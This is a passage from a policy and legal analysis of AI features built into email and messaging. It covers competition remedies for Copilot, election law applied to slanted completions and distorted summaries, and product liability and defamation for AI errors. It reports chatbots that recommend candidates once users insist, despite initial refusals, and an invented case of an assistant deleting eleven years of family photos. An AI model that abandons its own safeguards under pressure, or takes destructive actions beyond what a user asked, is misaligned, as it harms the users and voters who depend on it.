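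The first of these points is strong for the full Copilot licence, which a firm can choose not to buy, but weaker for Copilot Chat, which comes free with many business licences. An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) complained to the CMA about this free bundling and being shut out by Microsoft's own AI layer. The number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini shows that people like other assistants, but not that those assistants can work equally well inside Outlook. The CMA could settle much of this by connecting a rival to Outlook and testing whether it can read a thread, place a draft in the compose window and appear where Copilot appears.

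Others disagree about how far the CMA should go. The Coalition for Fair Software Licensing, an industry group, wants it to make Microsoft unbundle parts of its suites. ITIF, an American technology think tank, argues in *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026) that the investigation is too broad. The investigation groups office programs with operating systems, databases and security software, which Microsoft says are five distinct activities. This grouping matters less for Copilot than for the other products, because the office suite could qualify for strategic market status on its own.

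The consultation closed on 13 November. The CMA has published the responses and must decide by 13 February 2027 (*Proposed decision*, 2026). The proposal covers businesses and public bodies, so it would not directly help home subscribers to Microsoft 365, whose complaints about price fall under consumer law.

The US FTC has been investigating Microsoft since late 2024. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the agency had asked competitors about Microsoft's bundling of AI, security and identity software with Windows and Office. FTC investigations are normally confidential and can end without a case, so the report shows only that US officials have raised the same issue as the CMA.

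### Comparing the remedies

A regulator that finds a problem can require a version without the feature, access for rival assistants, or a choice screen where users pick their assistant.

Microsoft's separation of Teams, its meeting and chat program, from its office suites shows what makes the first remedy work. Slack, a competitor, complained to the European Commission in July 2020. In October 2023 Microsoft began selling European businesses suites without Teams, charging €2 less per user per month on its main plans for large companies. The Commission told Microsoft in June 2024 that this was not enough. In September 2025 the Commission accepted binding commitments from Microsoft to sell suites without Teams at a suitable discount, make Teams work better with rivals and let customers move their data. Microsoft applies these commitments worldwide, but the CMA notes that they are not legally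 enforceable in the UK.

The size of the discount matters because a customer who leaves out the built-in product usually has to pay for a replacement. That makes sense only if

$$v_r - v_b > r - d$$

where v_r and v_b are what the rival and the built-in product are worth to the customer, r is the rival's price and d is the discount. If the rival costs €7 a month and the discount is €2, the rival must be worth €5 a month more than Teams. With a discount of €5, it need be worth only €2 more.

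Hardly anyone chooses a version without the bundled feature when it costs the same. After the media player case, Microsoft had to offer Windows without the player, but it could charge the same price. By its own count, it sold 1,787 copies of that version in Europe, compared with 35.5 million copies of ordinary Windows XP. When a feature is free, as Gmail's Suggested Replies is, there can be no discount for going without it, so a version that leaves it out would help people who dislike the feature but do little for rivals.

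More than five years passed between Slack's complaint about Teams and the binding commitments, so even a good discount came after many firms had organised their work around Teams. The interim orders on WhatsApp took only months and are probably the better model for a market that changes as fast as the one for AI assistants.

Access would do more for a company competing with Copilot or Meta AI, because an assistant can't summarise a thread it can't read. But each rival that gains access is another company processing messages from people who never chose it. Google and whichever assistant her relative prefers might then both read the aunt's emails. An access rule for email therefore needs privacy limits, such as giving the assistant only the thread the user has opened. The dominant company shouldn't be the only judge of those limits, since it benefits from strict ones.

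A choice screen is cheap and deals directly with the default, but it works only if the alternatives can do the same job, so rival assistants first need access to the email program. Regulators also have to check that the company shows the screen. Microsoft promised in 2009 to show European Windows users a choice of browsers, then failed to show it to more than 15 million of them for over a year, and the Commission fined it €561 million in 2013. A screen for assistants would also need an option to have none, for users who want to write without suggestions.

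## Applying election law to suggestions and summaries

Election law, unlike competition law, deals directly with political messages, but legislators wrote most of it for campaigns, advertisers and broadcasters. Three cases show how it applies to software that helps people write and read.

In the first example, the aunt asks her relative about two candidates for mayor. Gmail suggests "has really impressed me" after one candidate's name and "worries me a bit" after the other's. In the second example, a party emails its supporters a promise to raise property tax on second homes, but the AI summary above the email leaves out "on second homes". In the third example, someone asks the assistant in a messaging app when the election is and gets a date two days too late. We assume that the company intended none of this.

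### Whether anyone is sponsoring a message

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) has governed political advertising since October 2025. It requires advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor, the person or organisation for whom they are prepared or spread. To count as political advertising, a message must be normally paid for, produced in-house or part of an advertising campaign. It must also come from a political actor, such as a party or candidate, or be "liable and designed to influence" an election, a vote or legislation.

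Gmail's warmer completion has no sponsor, and nobody designed it to influence the election for mayor. According to the Regulation's preamble, such design must be evident from factors such as the message's content, context and objective, and a regulator can't infer it from the effect alone. An experiment showing that the completions changed votes would therefore not be enough to establish design. Once the relative accepts and sends the words, they are probably also a political opinion expressed in a personal capacity, which the Regulation excludes.

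The answer changes if a candidate pays Google for the warmer words, because the candidate is then a sponsor and Google provides an advertising service. Freshfields explains that the Commission's draft guidance also counts benefits in kind, such as travel or access to events, as payment.

In the second case, the party's email is political advertising, but the summary is not. Google isn't paid to handle that particular message, and the Regulation exempts online intermediaries in that position. If the party hired an agency to send the email, the email needs a label, but nothing clearly requires Google to repeat the label in its summary. The United States has a similar gap. Political committees must say who paid for a mass email, and a summary can leave that line out.

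The wrong polling date isn't advertising at all.

### Email, private chats and public channels

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections, whether or not a sponsor is involved. But a service counts as an online platform only if it spreads information to the public, which generally rules out email and private messaging, where the sender chooses a limited number of recipients. These duties therefore don't cover Gmail's completions and summaries, however many people use them.

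The DSA partly covers WhatsApp. The European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026) concerns Channels, the feature for broadcasting updates to a wide audience. Channels had 51.7 million monthly EU users in the first half of 2025, according to Reuters' *EU to make WhatsApp more responsible for tackling harmful content* (2026). Meta had until mid-May 2026 to meet the extra duties that come with designation. Private messaging remains excluded from the DSA, so Meta must assess the risk of a false polling date spreading through a channel, but not through a private chat between friends.

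An answer from Meta AI is neither a channel post nor a message between friends. The Commission could argue that the assistant is part of the platform when it draws on channel posts or recommends channels. Otherwise, the DSA probably does not cover the third case either.

The rules that apply to an AI assistant depend on the product it is built into. In May 2024 the European Commission demanded information from Microsoft about the risk that generative AI in Bing, including its Copilot, could mislead voters with invented answers. It could do so because Bing is a designated search engine. Copilot in Outlook could give the same false answer without coming under the rules for designated search engines.

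### Systems intended to influence votes

The AI Act classifies as high-risk any system "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or how people vote. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), these rules apply from 2 December 2027, too late for the French presidential election that spring.

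Intention is the main obstacle. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) require that a system be directed towards electoral influence and "not merely be incidentally capable of it". The slanted completion and the distorted summary both fail that test. Under the draft, the provider also defines the system's intended purpose, so a company that secretly tuned its completions to favour a candidate could point to documents describing an ordinary writing aid. A regulator would have to show that the documents were false or use the AI Act's separate ban on manipulation, which requires significant harm.

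Political drafting doesn't change much either. The draft excludes tools that write slogans for a party to review and send. A tool that adjusts the tone of campaign texts that people have already written may be exempt because it only improves finished human work.

Under the draft, a general-purpose chatbot is not classed as high-risk if it has sufficient safeguards, such as refusing to give voting advice or providing only neutral information, like when and where to vote. But a neutral assistant can still give the wrong polling date. A company can therefore avoid the Act's accuracy requirement by limiting its assistant to procedural questions, even though a wrong answer could stop somebody from voting.

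In *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), the European Partnership for Democracy interprets the draft as covering general chatbots that lack such safeguards, because they could then work like voter advice tools. It wants the Commission to say this explicitly and explain which safeguards are enough. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, so providers should check whether it has addressed these points.

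| EU rule | Warmer completion | Distorted summary | Wrong polling date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political advertising regulation | Missed, unless somebody pays | Covers the party's email but not the summary | Missed, because it isn't advertising |
| DSA duties on systemic risk | Missed, because email isn't a platform | Missed, for the same reason | Probably missed, unless it spreads in a channel |
| AI Act's high-risk category | Missed, because nobody intended it | Missed, for the same reason | Missed if the assistant is meant to be neutral |

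### Deepfakes and false voting information in the United States

More than half of American states have laws on election deepfakes, but these laws rarely apply to private text. Most cover images, audio or video that falsely show a real person saying or doing something. Many also require the person who distributes the material to intend to deceive voters or harm a candidate. A completion doesn't depict anybody. The summary is closer to what these laws cover because it misstates what the party promised, but only its reader sees it. New York's definition includes text, though the law targets people who distribute political communications.

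Legal challenges have succeeded even against some of the laws on video. In August 2025 a federal judge in California struck down two of the state's election deepfake laws, holding that one violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and that the other conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what others post.

Section 230 would probably protect Google less for its own completions than for its spam filter. The main immunity covers information that somebody else provided, and Google's model writes the completions. A summary is harder to classify because it condenses another person's email, but any words that distort the email are new. Courts have not settled either question. A separate part of Section 230 protects services that block objectionable material in good faith, which fits a spam filter much better than a sentence the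 software has written.

State laws on false voting information seem to fit the third case because they often cover any means of communication, but a requirement of intent can make them hard to apply. Virginia, for instance, forbids telling a registered voter something false about the date, time or place of an election, but only if the speaker knows it is false and intends to impede the voter. A company whose assistant makes a mistake has neither the knowledge nor the intention. If the company ignored repeated reports of the error, a prosecutor could show knowledge, but would still have trouble proving that the company meant to impede voters.

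Australia's federal electoral law is better suited to mistakes. During an election period it forbids publishing anything likely to mislead an elector about casting a vote. A publisher can defend itself by proving that it didn't know, and couldn't reasonably have known, that the material was likely to mislead, but a company that had received complaints would struggle to prove that. It is uncertain whether an answer shown to one person counts as published. Australia's High Court has also read "casting" a vote narrowly, so the ban doesn't cover attempts to influence whom people choose, such as the slanted completion.

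American legislators could probably write a similar rule for voting dates and procedures, at least for companies that know about an error. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A rule punishing innocent mistakes would go further, and a court might reject it.

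### The dispute over Gmail's spam filter

No American court is known to have ruled on a politically slanted completion. The closest precedent concerns software that decides which campaign emails people see. During the 2020 election, researchers at North Carolina State University signed up new email accounts for campaign mailings. They reported in 2022 that Gmail had sent about 68% of emails from Republican candidates to spam, compared with about 8% of those from Democrats. Outlook and Yahoo sent a larger share of Democratic emails to spam, but the gap was smaller. Gmail's gap shrank when the researchers used the accounts as ordinary people would, and they said they had no reason to believe any of the companies had created the bias deliberately.

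The Republican National Committee sued Google in California that October, alleging that Gmail diverted its emails to spam mainly at the end of each month, when fundraising is most productive. A federal judge called the case close but dismissed it in August 2023, holding that Section 230 protected the filter and that the committee had not plausibly alleged bad faith. The judge dismissed an amended version for good in July 2024. The Federal Election Commission had meanwhile rejected a complaint that the filter was an illegal contribution to Democrats, finding that Google had credible commercial reasons for filtering spam. The same reasoning would make it hard to treat a slanted completion as a campaign contribution unless the company meant to help the candidate.

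The complaint returned in August 2025. Krebs on Security (2025) traces it to a New York Post story about a memo from Targeted Victory, a consultancy whose clients include the Republicans' Senate campaign committee. In the memo, the firm accused Gmail of suppressing emails with links to WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, while letting through links to its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue. On 28 August the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to Google's parent company, citing "recent reporting" that Gmail blocked Republican messages but not similar Democratic ones and warning of possible violations of the FTC Act (quoted in MediaPost, *FTC Warns Google Over Allegedly Partisan Spam Filters*).

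Google replied that its filter uses objective signals, such as how often people mark an agency's emails as spam, and applies them "equally to all senders, regardless of political ideology", as American Bazaar reported. Both sides could be describing the same facts. If recipients report WinRed emails more often, perhaps because campaigns send more of them, a filter designed without any political aim will become more likely to mark emails with WinRed links as spam. Comparing two emails that differ only in the link would show that the filter treats the links differently, but not why.

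*FTC claims Gmail filtering Republican emails threatens "American freedoms"* (Brodkin, 2025) points out that the FTC's letter revived complaints that a judge and the Federal Election Commission had already rejected. The letter was a warning, so it did not prove a violation or impose a penalty. Techdirt's opinion piece *FTC Chair Ferguson's Ridiculous Crusade* argues that the FTC has no authority to police political bias in a private company's editorial decisions.

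The Republicans who complained about Gmail's spam filter had better evidence than most critics of built-in AI features will have, because anyone can count the emails in a spam folder. Users have no similar way to check which completions Gmail might have offered for the other candidate.

### What companies restrict, and what still goes wrong

Companies have mostly responded to these risks by limiting the political content their software produces. In 2020 Google began removing search predictions that could be read as supporting or opposing a candidate, or as claims about how to vote. In 2024 it stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering many election questions and sent users to Google Search.

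Such restrictions cause complaints of their own, because a refusal that applies to only one side can look more partisan than an answer. In July 2024 Google's search box failed to suggest Donald Trump when people began typing a query about the recent assassination attempt. Google blamed outdated protections against predictions about political violence, but Republican members of Congress demanded explanations. That September Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, declined to give reasons for voting for Trump but gave several for voting for Kamala Harris. Amazon called it an error and fixed it.

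Even if a company's chatbot refuses to answer "Who should I vote for?", the same company's text completion may still finish a sentence that begins "I'm voting for her because".

New evidence from the 2026 midterms concerns chatbots that people chose to consult, rather than built-in suggestions and summaries. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) gives figures from a study of seven chatbots for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude's answers to voting questions contained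 false or outdated information about a third of the time, Copilot's a quarter of the time and ChatGPT's a tenth. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

In NPR's own test, four of five chatbots produced lists of candidates to vote for when pushed. Under the EU's draft guidelines, a provider will find it harder to argue that its safeguards are sufficient if its chatbot refuses voting advice at first but gives in when the user insists.

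The Washington Post asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every American county. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a ChatGPT guide that included a Missouri Senate seat that was not up for election. Many errors came from websites that seemed to have been written with AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had partnerships to supply reliable election information, but these didn't prevent serious mistakes. The chatbots failed to name the congressional district for 48% of addresses. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that they got 22% of the rest wrong, which means they identified the right district only about 41% of the time.

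Relatively few people seem to have relied on these answers. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8% of adults, or roughly 21 million people, were using chatbots for this purpose. Schaul and Duncan cite another survey in which two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information, but that question wasn't limited to 2026. If a fifth of the 21 million had asked one question about voting logistics, an error rate of 5.9% would mean about 250,000 potentially misleading answers. An assistant in an email or messaging program could reach more people, including many who would never seek out a chatbot. None of these tests measured completions or email summaries, so they don't show how often those are wrong.

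### The argument over a duty of neutrality

Lawmakers could respond to slanted completions by requiring companies to treat candidates and viewpoints evenly. One argument for this is that voters can't protect themselves from a slant they can't see. Newspaper readers usually know their paper's politics and can buy another, but a Gmail user sees one suggestion at a time, with nothing to compare it to. In the Cornell experiments, even people who were warned about the bias shifted their views towards it. Democracies have imposed such duties before. British broadcasters, for example, must treat political controversies with due impartiality.

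The main objection to applying election law is that somebody in government would have to decide what counts as neutral. If one candidate for mayor has a fraud conviction, equally favourable completions would flatter that candidate. If the software instead follows what people usually write about each candidate, it will favour whoever is more popular. A company could avoid this problem by suggesting no opinions after a candidate's name, but that would not cover issues such as fracking and the death penalty, which were the subject of the Cornell experiments. A rule that covered every political issue would need an official list of them.

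Officials have also shown how they might use the power. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He argued that a biased answer could deceive consumers. Ferguson sent his letter about spam a month later. Both complaints came from Republican officials and concerned the treatment of Republicans, but Democratic officials could use a neutrality duty in the same way.

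In the United States a general duty would probably be unconstitutional. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a state may not interfere with private companies' speech to achieve its own idea of ideological balance. The Court once let the government require balanced coverage from broadcasters, but mainly because radio frequencies were scarce, and writing software has no similar scarcity. A state could argue that a completion nobody at Google wrote or approved isn't Google's speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Whether completions are speech is therefore unsettled, but the user's message certainly is, and a rule about completions would influence its wording.

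The federal government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. An executive order of July 2025 requires agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". This could affect the version of Copilot that civil servants use, and perhaps everyone else's if Microsoft doesn't want to maintain two.

The EU has more room to legislate, though its Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects free expression. A neutrality duty there would be easier to defend if it covered only unrequested suggestions. Someone who asks for help writing a letter supporting a candidate should get a partisan letter, and a rule that prevented this would restrict the user far more than the company. For unrequested text, a regulator could check whether swapping the candidates' names changes the suggestion, which is a narrower question than whether the suggestion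 is fair. The regulator would still have to decide when differences between the candidates' records justify different text, and it should be independent of the politicians whose names it is testing.

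## Assigning liability when a suggestion or summary causes harm

Regulators enforce most of the laws described so far, but fines don't compensate someone harmed by a wrong summary. Whether that person can claim compensation depends mostly on what they lost. Courts compensate injuries fairly readily, lost money much less often and a changed opinion practically never. Damage to a reputation falls under defamation law, which works badly for text that only one person sees.

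### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Under product liability law, a manufacturer pays for harm that a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) applies this rule to all commercial software, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud. It replaces a directive of 1985, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product at all. The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. (The original text gave 9 December, until the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the date by a day.)

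Free products are covered if a company supplies them commercially, so Gmail is covered. Only people can claim, not companies, but they do not need a contract with the manufacturer. The aunt could therefore claim for an injury caused by her relative's email program, although consumer law gives her very little. If the program's maker had built in another company's defective model, she could claim the full amount from either company.

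A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect, given how the company presents the product and how people will foreseeably use it. A product is therefore not defective merely because its summary ruins a joke.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect arose after the product went on sale. It can't use that defence for software it still controls, including updates. This exception suits email programs because their makers change them constantly.

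The 1985 directive continues to govern products put on the market before the new rules' starting date, such as Gmail, which launched in 2004. An update brings an older product under the new rules only if it is a "substantial modification". Unless product safety law sets a different threshold, the update must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and must also change or increase the danger. Adding an agent that can delete files would probably qualify, but making summaries slightly shorter would not. For some years, lawyers will need to know when a company introduced a feature and what the feature changed.

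Claimants still have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but the Directive makes this easier. If a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court must presume a defect if the company doesn't comply, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

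Disclosure of evidence matters a good deal for summaries, because a program may word a summary differently the next time. A user who took no screenshot may have nothing to show a court, while the company may have kept logs.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and some will almost certainly be late. The law firm Reed Smith's summer survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and that twelve other countries had drafts. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), Germany passed its act on 8 October and published it on 27 October. On 4 December Austria still had only a ministry draft.

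A claimant in a country that misses the deadline can't rely on the Directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the claimant may be able to sue the state for the delay.

The national laws will also differ a little. Finland, for instance, won't let a manufacturer avoid liability by arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals seem to make the presumptions easier to obtain, which may conflict with the Directive because it generally forbids both stricter and weaker national rules.

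### Four invented cases

Assume that the new rules cover the product in each of these cases.

Suppose a clinic emails a patient about his new blood thinner and tells him to stop taking ibuprofen. The AI summary above the email mentions the new tablets but omits the instruction about ibuprofen. He takes both drugs and is hospitalised with internal bleeding. The Directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. The patient could recover his medical costs and lost earnings, plus compensation for pain if national law allows it.

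The company's best defence is that information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader had a toxic reaction. The Court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the new Directive's preamble also excludes information from the rules.

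The patient can answer that the clinic's information was correct and that the software, which is a product, removed the important part. According to the preamble, software can cause damage "through its execution", and a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm the behaviour causes. The patient's argument seems the better one, but the Court of Justice has not yet ruled on it. The company could hardly argue that the defect was undiscoverable, since errors in AI summaries are well known.

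If a user asks an assistant to remove duplicate photos and it deletes eleven years of family pictures, the user can recover what a specialist charges to restore them, because the Directive covers the destruction or corruption of data. If a free backup exists, there may be no financial loss to compensate. The Directive covers a laptop used for both work and private life, but not data used for both. A freelance photographer who kept holiday and client pictures in one archive could therefore lose most of the claim. Users can recover for sentimental value only if national law allows it.

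**A missed deadline.** A family must apply for a €3,000 renovation grant by 3 June. The summary gives the date as 30 June, and the family loses the grant. This is pure economic loss, meaning lost money that doesn't result from injury or property damage. The Directive excludes it, so the claim fails, even though the error is the easiest of the four to prove. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that businesses selling AI agents under their own brand will likewise be liable without proof of fault for injuries but not for lost money. It also reports that JPMorgan leaves an AI agent's losses with the customer.

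The family could sue under national law instead. French law allows claims for negligently caused financial loss more readily than German law, which generally requires a contract or a breach of a protective statute. They could also claim that the email service did not conform to the contract, but compensation for the lost grant would again depend on national law. EU law on unfair contract terms may stop the company from enforcing a clause that excludes its liability to a consumer.

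The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in such national claims, but withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps this left and the case for trying again. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Parliament is split, and quotes a Green member: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The comparison is a little misleading, because product liability law already covers an exploding charger but not harm like the missed deadline.

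If a biased completion shifts someone's opinion on fracking by half a point, a claim under the Directive fails even if the claimant proves the bias, because the Directive doesn't treat a changed opinion as damage. The same is true if a million people's opinions shift. Discrimination and breaches of privacy don't count as damage by themselves either, so a company that exposes confidential messages faces data protection claims instead.

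### Whether a notice or a click changes the result

Many built-in AI features carry a line telling users to check for errors. Under the Directive, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and the company can't exclude its liability by contract. The warning is still relevant because it is part of the product's presentation, which affects what people may expect. A specific warning ("This summary may omit medical instructions. Read the full email.") would carry more weight than a general one. But summaries are meant to save people from reading the original, so a company that tells everyone to read it anyway is asking them not to rely on a feature the company switched on.

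The user's own conduct can matter more than the notice. A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault. The patient might lose part of his claim if he had reason to open the email but carelessly didn't. The owner of the photos might lose more if the assistant listed the files and he approved the deletion without reading the list.

Clicking "send" has a different effect when someone other than the user is harmed. Suppose a Gmail user's aunt asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her new tablets, Gmail suggests "Yes, that's fine!", and the user sends it. She follows the advice and is injured. The user is a third party to her claim, and under the Directive a third party's act doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. She could recover in full from Google if she proved that the suggestion was defective and had caused her injury. Google could then seek a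 contribution from the user if national law allowed it.

| Case | Type of loss | Claim under the Directive | Error notice | User's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing medicine warning | Injury | Probably succeeds | No defence in itself | May reduce compensation |
| Deleted family files | Private data | Succeeds if the loss has a cost | No defence in itself | May reduce compensation, especially after careless approval |
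| Missed deadline | Money only | Fails | Makes no difference | Makes no difference |
| Shifted view | Opinion | Fails | Makes no difference | Makes no difference |

### Design, warnings and the American chatbot cases

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law, and claimants usually plead two kinds of defect. In a design-defect claim, they argue that the company should have built the product differently. Many states require them to identify a reasonable alternative design, while others ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. In a failure-to-warn claim, they argue that the company did not adequately warn of a risk it knew or should have known about. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), which concerns a death, pleads each kind of defect under both strict liability and negligence.

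A "check for errors" notice is a better defense against a failure-to-warn claim than against a design claim, because American courts generally don't let a company rely on a warning about a danger it could reasonably have designed out. Evidence that people disregard warnings makes a failure-to-warn claim harder to prove, because the claimant must usually show that a proper warning would have changed what happened. The same evidence helps a design claim, since it suggests that only a different design would have prevented the harm. The Cornell and Röttger experiments would be useful but indirect evidence, because they tested warnings about bias rather than factual errors.

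For the missing medicine warning, an alternative design is easy to describe. The program could show medical instructions in the sender's own words, or not summarise email from clinics. The National Law Review predicts that AI developers will argue that a model's output can't be traced to specific programming, so the usual design analysis doesn't fit. That objection is reasonable when the claim is about the model's wording, but much less convincing when it is about the decision to put a summary above medical email, because people at the company made that decision.

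Software companies also argue that they provide a service or publish ideas, and that neither is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones were safe to eat. A federal appeals court in California held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be a product.

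*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) is the leading chatbot case. A mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot, killed himself. A federal judge in Florida allowed the product liability claims to continue where they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling decided. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) says the judge rejected the argument that software can never be a product, while Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims* says the question remained open. Both descriptions are defensible because the judge treated the app as a product only for the purposes of an early ruling, and the case settled before anyone tested that theory on the evidence.

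The medicine case would be borderline under the distinction the judge drew in *Garcia* between a fault in an app and an expression within it. The patient would call the omission a fault, and the company would call the summary an expression. The patient could also argue, under *Winter*, that the summariser failed to do the job it was designed for.

More rulings should come from California, where *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026) groups several suits against OpenAI before one court. The grouping did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI also failed to get a federal suit over a murder-suicide dismissed or paused (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*), but its motion concerned a parallel state case. According to Mondaq, courts have not yet adopted a general theory of duty or defect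 for generative AI.

The chatbot cases are also an imperfect guide to email. Their claimants describe long, emotional conversations with a product that somebody chose to open, whereas a default-on summary reaches people who never asked for it. This difference helps a claimant in some ways. The company can't easily argue that the user accepted the risk, and an ordinary consumer expects an email program to show what the sender wrote. Leaving the feature off until the user turned it on would also be an obvious alternative design. But the user can open the original email with one tap, and a jury may think a patient should have read a message from his doctor.

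### Lost money and contract terms in the United States

American courts usually reject tort claims for the missed deadline too. Under the economic loss rule, a person who has suffered only financial harm from a product can't sue the maker in tort and must rely on contract law. Many states have exceptions, such as negligent misrepresentation, which allows suits against some people who supply information to guide others in business. A free email summary fits that exception poorly. The deleted photos are harder to classify, because courts disagree about whether data is property for this purpose.

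A contract claim depends on terms that the software company wrote. These typically disclaim any promise of accuracy, cap compensation at a small sum and send disputes to arbitration. Courts often enforce such terms when the loss is financial, but are much more reluctant when someone is injured. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods, a limit on damages for injury from consumer goods is presumed unconscionable. The terms shouldn't limit a claim by someone who never accepted them, but that person also has no contract to sue on.

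Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*) in the US Senate in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products and restrict terms that unconscionably limit liability. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue within four years. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*, the bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law, which raises concerns about fairness. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* explains that a deployer would be liable if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. An employer that merely left a summary tool on would therefore probably not be liable.

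The bill has not become law. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists its status as introduced, and PolicySoup shows it in the Senate Judiciary Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Durbin is retiring from the Senate, so a new version would need another Democratic sponsor.

### False statements, from autocomplete to AI summaries

Product liability law does not compensate for damage to reputation, so someone falsely described as a fraudster in a summary must sue for defamation or under a related law. The first cases about text suggested by software involved search boxes.

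In Germany, a businessman found that typing his name into Google produced the suggestions "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud). Google argued that these only reflected what other people had searched for. In May 2013 the Federal Court of Justice held that readers could take the suggestions to mean he had a real connection to those terms, and that Google was responsible for them as its own content. But Google did not have to check suggestions in advance, and became liable only if it failed to act after learning that one was unlawful.

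Albert Yeung, a Hong Kong entertainment magnate, sued Google because its search suggestions linked his name to triads, the local criminal gangs. In 2014 a judge refused to dismiss the case, finding it arguable that Google was a publisher because it had designed the system that produced the words. In *Trkulja v Google* (2018), Australia's High Court also let a case proceed, brought by Michael Trkulja, a Melbourne man whose name appeared with those of gangland figures. The court held that the search results and suggestions could imply that he was a criminal. Neither ruling decided whether Google was liable.

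The German rule about notice suited autocomplete because Google showed roughly the same suggestions to everyone and could stop a word from appearing after a name. It suits email summaries less well because a model writes a new one for each private thread. The company can correct the summary somebody complains about and still produce the same falsehood in different words for the next reader.

Newer cases concern whole sentences. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely told him that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. The journalist did not believe it. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, holding that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the statement as fact, partly because of the warnings he had seen, and that Walters had proved neither fault nor harm. A court could well rule differently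 on a summary that is on by default, because its reader has not chosen to consult a chatbot and has good reason to think the summary reflects the email.

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has a stronger claim of harm. It sued Google in 2025 because an AI summary in search results wrongly stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices. The company says customers cancelled contracts as a result, and it seeks more than $100 million. In Germany, a Hamburg court provisionally ordered xAI in September 2025 to stop its chatbot, Grok, from repeating a false claim that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. Publication was easy to prove because Grok had posted the claim on a public account.

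### Section 230 and text that software writes

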